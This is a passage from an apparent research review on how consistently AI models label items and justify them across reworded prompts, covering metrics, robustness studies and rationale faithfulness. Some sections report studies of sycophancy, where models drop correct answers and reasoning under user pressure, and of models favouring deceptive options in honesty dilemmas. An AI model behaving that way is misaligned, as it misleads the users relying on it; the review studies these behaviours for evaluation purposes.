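Σ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ

and it exceeds the plain average of *s*ᵢ over items by the covariance of *m* and *s* divided by the mean of *m*. For Model B, that is 0.096/2.6 = 0.037. The rule therefore raises the score only when items with steadier labels also have more similar rationales. If the hard items had the more similar rationales, it would lower the score instead.

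Borderline images plausibly have both less stable labels and more varied rationales, but the study doesn't test this. If five of the ten items were hard instead of two, Model B would score 0.725 and Model A 0.650. The scores in the study span only about 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 to 0.08 could easily change the models' ranking.

InternVL2-8B is in the same position as Model A in the binary task. It labelled every image sarcastic, so all 7,227 of its rationale pairs counted, including those for the most ambiguous images. The other models lost two pairs for every image with a split label, so their averages give more weight to easier images.

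In the scoring tasks, the rule also depends on the 0.5 cut-off. Two rationales with sarcasm scores of 0.45 and 0.55 have different derived labels, so the pair is discarded, while a pair with scores of 0.55 and 1 is kept. Discarding pairs was also less necessary in these tasks, because every prompt asked for a reading from the same perspective.

Leaving out unusable outputs can have a similar effect. *PragMatch* (2026), a newer sarcasm benchmark for vision-language models, scores yes-or-no verdicts and excludes any output without a valid one. If a model's invalid outputs come mostly from difficult images, its score mainly reflects how it does on the easier ones.

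### Reporting how much was left out

The simplest improvement is to report the share of pairs kept. When no outputs are missing, this share equals raw agreement, so reporting it requires no extra work. Model B's rationale score would then read "0.777 on 87% of pairs". Alpha can't replace this figure, because the same alpha can correspond to different shares depending on the label proportions. An alpha of 0.742 corresponds to about 87% of pairs if the two labels are equally common, but to nearly 98% if one label makes up 95% of the labels.

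Reporting the share shows that selection took place but doesn't correct for it. One way to reduce the bias is to average the similarities within each item, then average over items. Each hard item then counts as much as an easy one, and both models score 0.740. This works well with three wordings and two labels, because at least two of the three labels always match, so no item drops out. With only two wordings, Model B could change its label between wordings on both hard items. Both would then drop out, raising its score to 0.80. An item can also drop out of the three-way task if each wording gives it a different label. The result should include the number of items that drop out.

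Another option is to compare two models only on the pairs that both keep. In the example, both models then score 0.777, which correctly shows no difference between their rationales. But this covers only cases where both models are stable. Kayser and colleagues faced a similar choice because they rated explanations only when the model had answered correctly. They decided against using only the questions that every model got right, since this would favour questions the weakest model could answer, and a later model might fail on some of them. Instead, they put the questions in one random order and took each model's first 300 correct answers, so that the samples overlapped as much as possible.

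With 12 models, a common set could also become very small. If each model lost 10% of its pairs independently, only 28% would remain for all 12. In practice, the models would often change their labels on the same images, so more pairs would remain, but they would still be the easy ones. Comparing the models two at a time would be better.

Shukla and colleagues propose comparing only the rationales that support the model's most common answer. With three wordings and two labels, this keeps the same pairs as the same-label rule, so it wouldn't have changed the binary results in the sarcasm study. With more wordings, the two rules can differ. If ten wordings split six to four, the same-label rule keeps 15 pairs from the majority and 6 from the minority, while the majority rule keeps only the 15. The majority rule suits a researcher who plans to use the majority label and wants to know whether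 the reasons for it are stable. It doesn't remove the selection effect, since items with a narrow majority still contribute fewer pairs.

When fewer than two rationales support the most common answer, Shukla et al. set the stability score to 0 and have the method abstain from a verdict. Without the abstention, the 0 would look like a finding that the reasons conflict, when there was no pair of reasons to compare.

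A researcher could also avoid the selection by fixing the label in advance and asking, under each wording, for the best reason to call an item sarcastic. Every pair would then be comparable. The sarcasm-scoring task comes close to this, although its prompts also let the model explain why no sarcastic reading works. However, a model may justify an assigned label differently from one it chose itself, so the result might not apply to ordinary classification.

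### Joint scores

A joint score combines label agreement and rationale agreement in one number. Research on explanations offers a precedent, in which the question is whether a model answers correctly and explains its answer well. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) distinguishes three ways to score the explanations:

- Filtered: score only the explanations of correct answers.
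- Unfiltered: score all explanations.
- Scaled: multiply each explanation's score by the score for its answer, so an explanation of a wrong answer counts as 0.

These conventions are easy to confuse. The paper notes that an earlier study described the scaled method but seems to have reported filtered results. *NLX-GPT* (2022) reports filtered and unfiltered scores separately, which lets readers see the filter's effect.

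The sarcasm study uses a filtered score that selects pairs by label agreement instead of correctness. An unfiltered score would include Model B's four different-label pairs. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.90 because the model reused a sentence pattern, Model B would score 0.793, even further above Model A. The scaled score counts those pairs as 0, which gives Model A 0.740 and Model B 0.673 and puts the more consistent model ahead. It equals the share of pairs kept multiplied by the average similarity of those pairs, which for Model B is 0.867 × 0.777 = 0.673.

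Kayser and colleagues use the same kind of product so that a model can't gain an advantage by writing a few good explanations while neglecting the task. Their results for questions about photographs show how much it can change a ranking:

| Model | Answer score | Explanation score, correct answers only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
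| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |

RVT has the second-best explanations when only correct answers count, but it comes last on the product because it answered fewer questions correctly.

Kayser et al. acknowledge that counting an explanation of a wrong answer as 0 is a simplification. The corresponding assumption in a consistency study is that two rationales with different labels never share a reason. That was nearly true in VariNLI-VE, where only 14 of the 428 different-label pairs had similar reasons.

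A bigger problem is that 0 may be far below any score real text would get. Suppose unrelated sentences have a BERTScore of 0.83. Model C keeps 90% of its pairs, with an average of 0.85, so its reasons are barely more alike than unrelated text. Model D keeps 80%, with an average of 0.95. The products are 0.765 and 0.760, which puts Model C slightly ahead. If the scores are rescaled so that 0.83 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, the averages become 0.118 and 0.706, and the products become 0.106 and 0.565. The joint score shouldn't use raw similarity, because its narrow range lets differences in label agreement dominate the result.

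Shukla and colleagues combine their four components with a weighted geometric mean, which is close to 0 whenever one component is. They argue that an ordinary average stays too high when one component is low. If three components are 0.9 and the fourth is 0, the average is still 0.675. With only two components and equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks models in the same order as the product does. Unequal weights can change the order, and they need justification. Shukla and colleagues plan to set theirs using expert judgements.

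Alpha doesn't fit easily into such a formula, because it can be negative or undefined. InternVL2-8B would have no joint score in the binary task, even though it never changed a label. Raw agreement avoids this problem but gives a perfect score to a model that returns the same label for every input.

Any joint score also hides which output was unstable. If the score is the product of the two agreement rates, a model with label agreement of 0.9 and rationale agreement of 0.6 scores 0.54. A model with those values reversed gets the same score, even though its labels need checking and the first model's explanations do. A joint score may help rank many models quickly, but only if both components are reported beside it.

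### The fourfold table

If a human coder or a validated judge can decide whether two rationales give the same reason, we don't have to exclude any pairs. Suppose a coder finds the same reason in every pair on the easy items. Suppose also that, on the hard items, the coder finds different reasons in every same-label pair and the same reason in one of Model B's four different-label pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
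|---|---|---|
| Same label, same reason | 24 | 24 |
| Same label, different reason | 6 | 2 |
| Different label, same reason | 0 | 1 |
| Different label, different reason | 0 | 3 |

Among same-label pairs, the share with the same reason is 80% for Model A and 92% for Model B, which repeats the misleading result of the same-label rule. Across all pairs, both models give the same label for the same reason 80% of the time. This is also a joint score, but it is easy to interpret as the chance that someone who switches wordings gets the same answer for the same reason. The table also shows that when Model A is unstable, it keeps its label and changes its reason, while Model B changes both in three of its six unstable pairs.

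The table for the sarcasm study would have 7,227 pairs per model and task, so a researcher would probably code a random sample by hand and use a judge for the rest. The sample should include different-label pairs, because a judge tested only on same-label pairs might treat every change of label as a change of reason.

When only similarity scores are available, it helps to report them separately for items with unanimous labels and items with split labels. Model B scores 0.80 on the first group and 0.50 on the second, so its rationales are less alike where its labels are unstable. Model A has no split items, but its rationales also average 0.50 on the items that Model B split.

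## What robustness studies have found

Most researchers who test how models respond to rewording record only labels, so they never have to decide how to combine labels with reasons. Their prompts often rule out an explanation. Those of Barrie and colleagues, for example, end with "Respond nothing else". The sarcasm study is unusual because it compared both labels and reasons across equivalent prompts. MEDEQUALQA and Vasilyev's study also compared explanations, but the first varied the patient's pronouns and the second varied the chatbot, not the wording of the task. The label-only studies do show which tasks are sensitive to wording, but their numbers are hard to compare with one another.

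### Twelve annotation tasks

Barrie and colleagues call their alpha across prompt variants the Prompt Stability Score. They set two tasks for each of six collections of political texts, and the study produced about 3.1 million labels. For each task, a paraphrasing model wrote ten variants of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5. GPT-3.5 then labelled up to 500 items under every variant. They calculated alpha separately at each temperature, so each task has a curve instead of a single score. In their guidance to other researchers, they count temperatures up to about 2 as mild rewording.

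The table separates the seven tasks whose scores fell below 0.8 or swung widely under mild rewording from the five steadier ones:

| Texts | Steadier tasks | Unsteady tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by US senators | Author's party; populist language | |
| British party manifestos | Left or right; ten-point scale | |
| Profiles of American voters | Vote, with party and ideology given | Vote, without them |
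| *New York Times* articles | | Sentiment of all articles; sentiment of short articles |
| Tweets about Donald Trump | | Stance, two options; stance, three options |
| Survey answers on the country's main problem | | Six categories; twelve categories |

The researchers designed the tasks in each pair to differ in difficulty, for example by adding categories or shortening the texts. But in five of the six collections, both tasks were on the same side of the table. The type of text, or something about the original prompt, seems to have mattered more than the number of categories.

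The news prompt has a fault that could explain its low scores. Its instruction is to label each article's sentiment "as positive or negative", but the line on answer format includes a code for neutral. That line stayed the same in every variant while the rest of the prompt changed. A paraphrase that stressed the choice between two sentiments might have discouraged neutral answers, and a looser one might have allowed them. The low alpha would then be a useful warning about this prompt but weak evidence about news articles in general.

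Malformed outputs explain the low scores on the survey answers. The model had to return an arbitrary code, such as 48 for coronavirus or 15 for Europe, for texts that averaged about two tokens. When Barrie and colleagues removed every output that wasn't in the required number format and cut each temperature's data to the same size, agreement on both survey tasks rose sharply. The same steps barely raised agreement on the voter profiles without party and ideology, so answer format was not the problem there.

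This makes filtering an easy first check, but a high alpha afterwards shows agreement only among the outputs that remain. If GPT-3.5 failed mainly on ambiguous survey answers, the filter also removed the hardest comparisons. A researcher using the original prompts would still have to deal with the unusable outputs.

The voter task is probably unstable because the profiles don't contain enough information. Without a person's party or ideology, the model has to guess the vote from the remaining details, and the prompt includes an instruction to guess if the answer is unknown. This task also had the lowest agreement when the researchers repeated one prompt without changing it, so rewording can't explain all of the disagreement.

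A newer model, GPT-4o mini, didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers used it to rerun the four tasks that were least stable after filtering, its labels were more stable overall but about as unstable as before on the voter task. On the manifestos, GPT-4o was more stable than a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both when prompts were repeated and when they were reworded. All of these models are now old, so the exact scores are of little use for choosing a model today, but a better model still can't recover a fact that the text leaves out.

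### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues took more care than most to make their paraphrases equivalent. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The rest had to pass a check by a language model and a test of two-way entailment. People reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset.

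Rewording usually changed a model's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual results changed much more, and not only for GPT-3.5. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B got 16.9% right both in the original wording and by its most common result, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. (Some of these differences may be between a wrong answer and no answer, since the study scores the two separately.)

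The share of questions with any disagreement across wordings ranged from 4.2% to 47.6%. A low share isn't always a good sign, as the results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, illustrate:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Questions with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 10.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 51.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% | 49.0% | 35.6% |
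| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 97.2% | 5.0% |

The two middle columns come from a subset of the questions in the original wording. The two most consistent models declined to answer in more than 95% of cases. This is the constant-label problem again, and readers could easily miss it in a table that reported only disagreement.

Consistency also differed greatly between types of question. GPT-4.1's results varied across wordings on 29.7% of SimpleQA questions and 21.0% of TruthfulQA questions, but on only 15.1% of a set of school arithmetic problems and 7.7% of a set of harder mathematics problems. A single figure for a model's consistency would therefore depend mostly on which questions were used.

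Faghih and colleagues also measure the share of questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording, and treat this as an estimate of knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. For some models, this share is about 30 percentage points above ordinary accuracy. Hidden knowledge could explain the gap, but so could luck. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing right under each wording would get at least one right answer in ten wordings 65% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely to inflate the share of questions answered correctly under every wording.

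*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models and one text-only model on multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. The study changed the wording of the questions but kept the slide, the content of the question and the correct answer the same. Here too, accuracy did not detectably change for any of the four models, but 8–23% of the answers did.

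When the researchers also varied the sentence introducing the task, or added a line giving the model a persona, 25% of the answers changed, and consistency across all variants fell to 0.57. SlideChat, a pathology model, was the most stable of the four, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the introductory sentence varied.

Zhang and colleagues call this instability disqualifying in the clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. That seems right for a diagnostic tool, but it is less clear that these models were making diagnoses. In another of the paper's experiments, SlideChat answered 74.8% of 1,227 questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. SlideChat's base language model got only 43.5% without the slide, so SlideChat had apparently learned patterns in this type of question during training. If the slide hardly affects an answer, rewording the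 question may just make the model switch from one learned guess to another.

The paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so the share of the 8–23% due to wording is unknown. It also covers only answer choices, and the researchers note that free text may behave differently.

Accuracy gives only a lower limit on how many answers change between prompts, because gains and losses cancel out. If a model scores 60% under one prompt and 50% under another, at least 10% of its answers must have changed, but the true figure could be far higher. If it scores 60% under both, the lower limit is zero.

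### Shifts between neighbouring categories

The *Global Automation Atlas* labels tasks by their exposure to automation, from 0 (no credible way to automate the task) to 3 (a large share of it could be automated), and counts levels 2 and 3 as exposed. Its check on wording used 1,000 tasks, 250 from each level. GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions three times, changing the sentences and the order of the sections but keeping the numerical thresholds and the permitted answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had produced the original labels, then labelled the tasks again.

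Agreement on exposure was 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% for the three versions, and the sampling makes it possible to correct these figures for chance. Exactly half of the original labels were "exposed", so expected chance agreement is 50% no matter how often the reworded prompts produced that label. If no outputs were missing, Cohen's kappa is 0.77, 0.74 and 0.69, which is respectable but below the usual 0.80 threshold.

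Between 96% and 98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original label, well above the 50% to 75% expected from random relabelling. That range arises because a new label of 0 or 3 is within one level of half the sample, and a new label of 1 or 2 is within one level of three quarters of it. Large jumps were rare, and most of the disagreement was between neighbouring levels.

The three reworded versions agreed more closely with one another than with the original. Across all three, 99.8% of tasks stayed within one level. One possible reason for the difference in agreement is that GPT-5.4 wrote all three versions, so they may share a style. Another possible reason is the sampling. If a researcher picks 250 tasks because they received a particular label, some will have received it by chance, and their labels will tend to change when the model labels them again under any prompt. Repeating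 the original prompt on the same 1,000 tasks would show how large this effect is.

Switching to another model changed more labels than rewording did. When GPT-5.4 mini labeled nearly all of the tasks using the original instructions, its labels matched the first model's 75.1% of the time on exposure and 48.1% of the time on the exact level. The rewording and model comparisons used different samples, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

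Each label in the Atlas comes with a short rationale. The researchers compared rationales for the same task in rich and poor countries, but not across the reworded prompts. If the reworded runs also returned rationales, as their shared response format suggests, comparing them would have taken little extra work.

The comparison between countries shows why such work needs a good measure of whether two reasons are the same. The researchers sorted pairs of rationales by word overlap and embedding similarity. About three quarters of the pairs had few words in common but similar meanings, and the paper describes this group as "Same task, different reasoning". Its example is calculating costs for bills or commissions. The rationale for Saudi Arabia is that this is a rule-based process that standard business software automates. For Burundi, it is that the calculation is deterministic and standard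 business software can already do it. These are the same reason in different words, but their low word overlap (a Jaccard similarity of 0.12) put them in the group labelled as different.

### Short answers about images

Work on vision-language models has often used free-text answers a few words long, which are harder to match than labels. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) counted two answers as consistent if their embedding similarity was above 0.7, a cut-off based on an existing benchmark of sentence similarity. They tested nine models by rewording the question, by redrawing the image in another style, and by asking what object was hidden under different kinds of mask. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also included a control that many later studies lack, sending each model the same question and image four times.

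| Model | Consistent answers, identical question | Consistent answers, reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 86.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4V | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 58.6% | 36.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 48.2% |

The first column shows that about 15% of GPT-4o's answers differed even when the same prompt was repeated. Its score of 60.9% under rewording therefore reflects a drop of about 25 points due to wording, rather than the full 39. BLIP-2 ran at temperature 0, so its perfect score under repetition is not evidence that its answers would stay the same under rewording.

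Some of the remaining drop comes from how the questions were reworded. One original question was what material the vessels in a picture were made of, and the correct answer was copper. A rewording began "Can you identify the material", and several models answered "yes". A person would understand the request, but "yes" answers the new question literally and counts as inconsistent with "copper". People who checked 300 of the rewordings judged 93% of them equivalent to the originals.

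The cut-off causes errors of its own. "Person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of 0.54, so a model that gave both answers about the same figure would count as inconsistent, even though both could be true. The score also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. One model in the copper example answered "stainless steel" all three times and scored 100% for consistency.

The results on masked objects show more clearly that a model can be consistent without being accurate. BLIP-2 gave consistent answers 82% of the time, but its answers contained the correct object only 28% of the time. Gemini was consistent 45% of the time and included the correct object 55% of the time. People who tried 100 of the examples were consistent 95% of the time, so the masks alone don't explain the models' inconsistency.

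Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested 61 types of prompts on ten models and three multiple-choice benchmarks of images and videos. They reported that accuracy varied by up to 15% for some prompts and models. Accuracy across repeated runs of the open models on one benchmark had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points, so random variation can't explain differences that large.

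However, many of the 61 prompts aren't equivalent. One tells the model to act as a careless student who often overlooks visual details. Another gives a 25% chance that the answer is option A. A model that follows such instructions ought to behave differently, so the study measures sensitivity to prompts in a broad sense. It reports accuracy for each prompt but doesn't count how many answers changed or examine reasons, and many of its prompts ask for only a letter.

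Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive to phrasing than the open ones, perhaps because they follow instructions more closely. Part of the difference could come from sample size, because the researchers saved money by testing the commercial models on only 100 of the 4,000 videos in one benchmark. Suppose each new prompt changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. Accuracy would then typically move by about 3 points on 100 questions, but by only 0.5 points on 4,000. The commercial models would look more sensitive on that benchmark even if they weren't. A comparison restricted to the other two benchmarks, which have no such gap in sample size, would be more convincing.

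### A study that scored answers and reasoning

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, scored both the label and the reason across several wordings to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user against the evidence. They showed five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. Whenever a model answered correctly, they asked again with an added user message supporting a wrong answer. The message took one of five forms: a bare statement, a belief, a confident conviction, an appeal to authority or an appeal to what other people think.

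Two language models judged whether the final answer had switched to the user's and whether the reasoning had given way to the user's claim, and a third model broke ties. When the message was in the same prompt as the question, the reasoning gave way in 57% of cases after a bare statement and 25% after an expression of conviction.

To test whether these differences came from the exact wording, the researchers wrote three more versions of each message and reran part of the experiment. In log odds, the spread between the five forms of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between versions of the same form. Statements still had the strongest effect, followed by appeals to authority, but the order of the weaker forms was no longer clear. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect comes from the form of pressure rather than the wording. That is fair for the two strongest forms, but the spread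 between wordings was still about half the spread between forms, large enough that a researcher who had tried only one sentence for each form could easily have ranked the weaker ones wrongly.

The results for reasoning and answers were almost the same, both across wordings and in the study as a whole. For single prompts, the rates of sycophantic reasoning and sycophantic answers differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points. However, the study measured something narrower than whether reasons and labels are equally stable.

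The researchers compared rates rather than individual items, and two versions of a message could each sway the model on 40% of the questions but not on the same ones. The reasoning score is a yes-or-no label for whether the reasoning gives way to the user. Two chains of reasoning that both give way count as the same, even if one misreads the image and the other only defers to the user. In the terms used for the car picture, this is close to comparing conclusions, which tends to repeat what label agreement already measures.

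The researchers tried to classify how the reasoning went wrong, using five types based on where it first drifted. Pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 on whether the reasoning had failed at all, and the judges did about as well. The annotators' kappas were only 0.35 to 0.46 on the type of drift. A coarse score for reasons can therefore be reliable when a more detailed one isn't, and the detailed one is closer to what rationale agreement requires.

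A further experiment tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five forms of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, and had it answer again with the user's message still in place. This corrected 79.2% of the answers to the mathematics questions and 31.4% of those to the pathology questions, so the reasoning mattered more for mathematics. However, if the restored reasoning already stated the correct answer, the model may have copied it instead of working it out again.

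### Training for agreement

Some researchers train models to answer consistently. Chou and colleagues added a small network, called an adapter, to each of two existing vision-language models and trained only the adapter, using about 17,000 reworded questions along with restyled and masked images. On new reworded questions, the share of consistent answers rose by about 10 percentage points for both models, while accuracy hardly changed. On a standard benchmark, one model's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.1%.

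These gains may not extend to other kinds of rewording, because the same procedure produced the questions for training and testing. The researchers scored only the answers. In their example prompt, they ask for a "very-short answer", which leaves no room for a reason.

Flip-Flop Consistency, a training method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, has the same limitation. Its reported gain of 11.62% is in raw agreement, which covers only labels.

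After training on labels, a model might settle on one reason for each item, or it might give the same label for reasons that still depend on the wording. It could also start to favour a default label, which would raise raw agreement without improving its judgements. To distinguish these outcomes, a researcher would need to check the label proportions and have people or a validated judge compare the reasons before and after training. The test should use new items and a different source of paraphrases.

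A model can be trained to give the answer that most wordings produce, which requires no human labels. This would make the model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks. In 39 of the 52 combinations, the most common result across wordings was correct less often than the result for the original wording, and in only eight was it correct more often. The differences were mostly small, and the original questions might have an advantage if some models had seen them in training.

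Faghih and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They had each model write several paraphrases of a question and then answer with those paraphrases in view. Correct answers on a subset of SimpleQA rose for six of the seven models, which the researchers present as an improvement. But wrong answers often rose much more:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
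|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% |

For GPT-3.5 and Qwen 3, the main effect was to replace refusals with wrong answers. Only GPT-4.1 gained more correct answers than wrong ones. The table also does not show consistency, which the researchers could have measured only by rewording the questions again.

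### Why the numbers can't share a scale

Comparing these results directly can be misleading. A model with 8% changed answers is not necessarily steadier than one with 30% disagreement, as the following example shows. Suppose a model always gives the same label to 80% of the items, and is equally likely to give either of two labels to the other 20%, independently for each wording. A researcher tests it on the original prompt and ten paraphrases.

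| Statistic | A study that used it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | Ismithdeen and colleagues | 0 |
| Items where the original label differs from the most common one | Faghih and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Items where one paraphrase changes the label | *Global Automation Atlas* (as agreement) | 10% |
| Items with any disagreement | Faghih and colleagues | 20% |
| Alpha, if the two labels are equally common | Barrie and colleagues | 0.80 |
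| Alpha, if one label makes up 90% of the total | Barrie and colleagues | 0.44 |

Every row in the table describes a model with the same rate of change. The 0.7 cut-off in *MM-R3* can't be added because its result would depend on how similar the model's different answers are. The trolley-problem test had the same difficulty within a single paper.

Comparisons within a study are safer, and several suggest that much of the instability is in borderline cases. Answers changed much more than accuracy did, both for factual questions and for tissue slides. Labels were least stable where the input left the answer open, as in the voter profiles, and most changes in the Atlas were between neighbouring levels. None of these studies shows that the instability is confined to borderline cases.

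Newer or larger models were usually more consistent than older or smaller ones tested in the same study. This pattern can't safely be extrapolated to the strongest current models, because most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The more recent ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, are mainly small versions built for low cost. The best evidence on a current model will probably come from a new test on the researcher's own task, with the original prompt repeated as a control.

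## What agreement and disagreement allow one to conclude

A researcher who finds high agreement on both labels and reasons needs a further premise to conclude that the labels are right, or that the stated reasons produced them. She also needs one to conclude from low agreement that the model is faulty. No agreement score can supply these premises.

### From stable labels to correct labels

The argument for correctness has two premises:

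1. The model gives an item the same label under every equivalent wording.
2. A model with good grounds for a label would keep it when the wording changed, and a model without them would not.

An agreement score can show that a model gives the same label across the wordings tried, but a model can do this without having good grounds for its labels. A model that labels every picture "sarcastic" never changes its label and has no grounds for any of them. A model that consistently applies a misconception would also get a high agreement score.

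The labels a model keeps across wordings may be right more often than the labels it changes. The size of the difference depends on how many of its mistakes it repeats under every wording. Suppose a model always gives the right label on 60% of items, always gives the same wrong label on 15%, and picks at random between two labels, one of them right, on the other 25%. Its accuracy under any one wording is 72.5%. Three wordings give the same label on 81% of items, and 78% of those unanimous labels are right. Adding more wordings exposes more of the random picks, but the accuracy of unanimous labels can never pass 80%, because the repeated mistakes remain. If the mistakes had been independent from one wording to the next, three matching labels would have been right 95% of the time.

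Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested the weaker claim in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question and left the question unchanged. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." For each question, they sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and gave a higher score the less the distribution of answers changed. The table compares how well this score and three others distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over 16 models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

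| Benchmark | Neutral sentence added | Identical prompt repeated | Question paraphrased | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
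| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Consistency across paraphrases beat chance on all six benchmarks, which supports the weaker claim. But on every benchmark it did slightly worse than consistency across repeats of the identical prompt, which takes less work to measure. Wu and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing model sometimes changed the meaning of a question. If so, the correct answer may have changed too, and the score would count a correct change of answer as instability.

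The method in the first column did best, but its score measures whether the distribution of answers changes, not whether the answers agree. A model that split its answers evenly between two options, both with and without the added sentence, would therefore get a perfect score. The score is closer to the (*p* − *q*)² that separates the effect of wording from noise.

Stability predicted accuracy least well on the statistics questions. When Wu and colleagues sorted questions by accuracy and consistency, they found a sizeable cluster of statistics questions that the models consistently got wrong, as one would expect if consistent mistakes limit how well stability predicts accuracy. Consistency scores also can't be read as probabilities of being correct. On SimpleQA, consistency across paraphrases differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 41 percentage points.

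Stability may also be related to honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, altered the punctuation and swapped the order of the options. Answers that had favoured deception flipped much more often than those that had favoured honesty. The same happened when they resampled the answers or added random noise to the model's internal activations.

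Some of this asymmetry may arise simply because honest answers are more common. When the models answered without reasoning first, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. If rewording moves as many answers from honest to deceptive as it moves back, the flip rate will be four times as high among the deceptive answers, because there are only a quarter as many of them. This would happen even if the flips were random. Stability would then also be a poor screen for deception. If 2.5% of all answers flipped in each direction, the share of honest answers would rise from 80% overall to only 82% among those that didn't flip.

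Another test by Yuan and colleagues is less open to this explanation. They took pairs of internal states that led Gemma 3 12B to the same recommendation and moved gradually from one state to the other. The model kept its recommendation along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. A smaller Qwen model showed no difference until the researchers added noise. Deception may therefore be less stable in some models, although the study covers what models recommend to others, not whether they deceive anyone themselves.

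### From stable reasons to real reasons

The corresponding argument about rationales is that a reason invented after the fact would vary with the wording, while a report of the actual process would not, so a reason that stays the same must be the real one. This is a strong conclusion because it amounts to claiming that the rationale is faithful. The definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate.

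The main objection comes from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), who argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that comparing a model's outputs can show whether they are consistent with each other, but not what happened inside the model. The process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the answer, and may not even use the same parameters. They therefore call such tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several supposed tests of faithfulness on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests.

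The self-consistency in question is between an answer and its own explanation. Explanations don't have to agree across wordings to be faithful. If wording A leads a model to rely on the clash between the caption and the car repair, and wording B leads it to rely on the phrase "to me", faithful explanations would have to differ.

If two rationales for the same label name different factors, either the process that produced the label changed or at least one rationale left something out. Le and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry, in which an explanation that conflicts with the model's behaviour counts against faithfulness, but one that fits the behaviour doesn't establish it, since the model may have reached the same answer in another way.

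Invented reasons can also be stable, because a model can attach the same stock rationale every time. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether a picture conveys a message persuasively. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model answered yes and gave the presence of a coffee machine as its reason, although people had found the picture unpersuasive. Of the rationales that Phi-3.5-Vision gave for a "yes", 65% relied on the mere presence of something related to the message, compared with 2% for Gemma 3 4B. A rationale like this fits almost any wording of the prompt. It might be faithful, if the model does answer yes whenever it recognises the object, but agreement across wordings wouldn't show whether it is.

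The same study compared rationales that four larger models wrote with and without the correct label supplied. The average embedding similarity was 91.6%, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that supplying the label has little effect on what the rationales say. It also means that a model's justification for a label someone else chose can look much like an explanation of its own choice, so embedding similarity is a poor way to tell the two apart.

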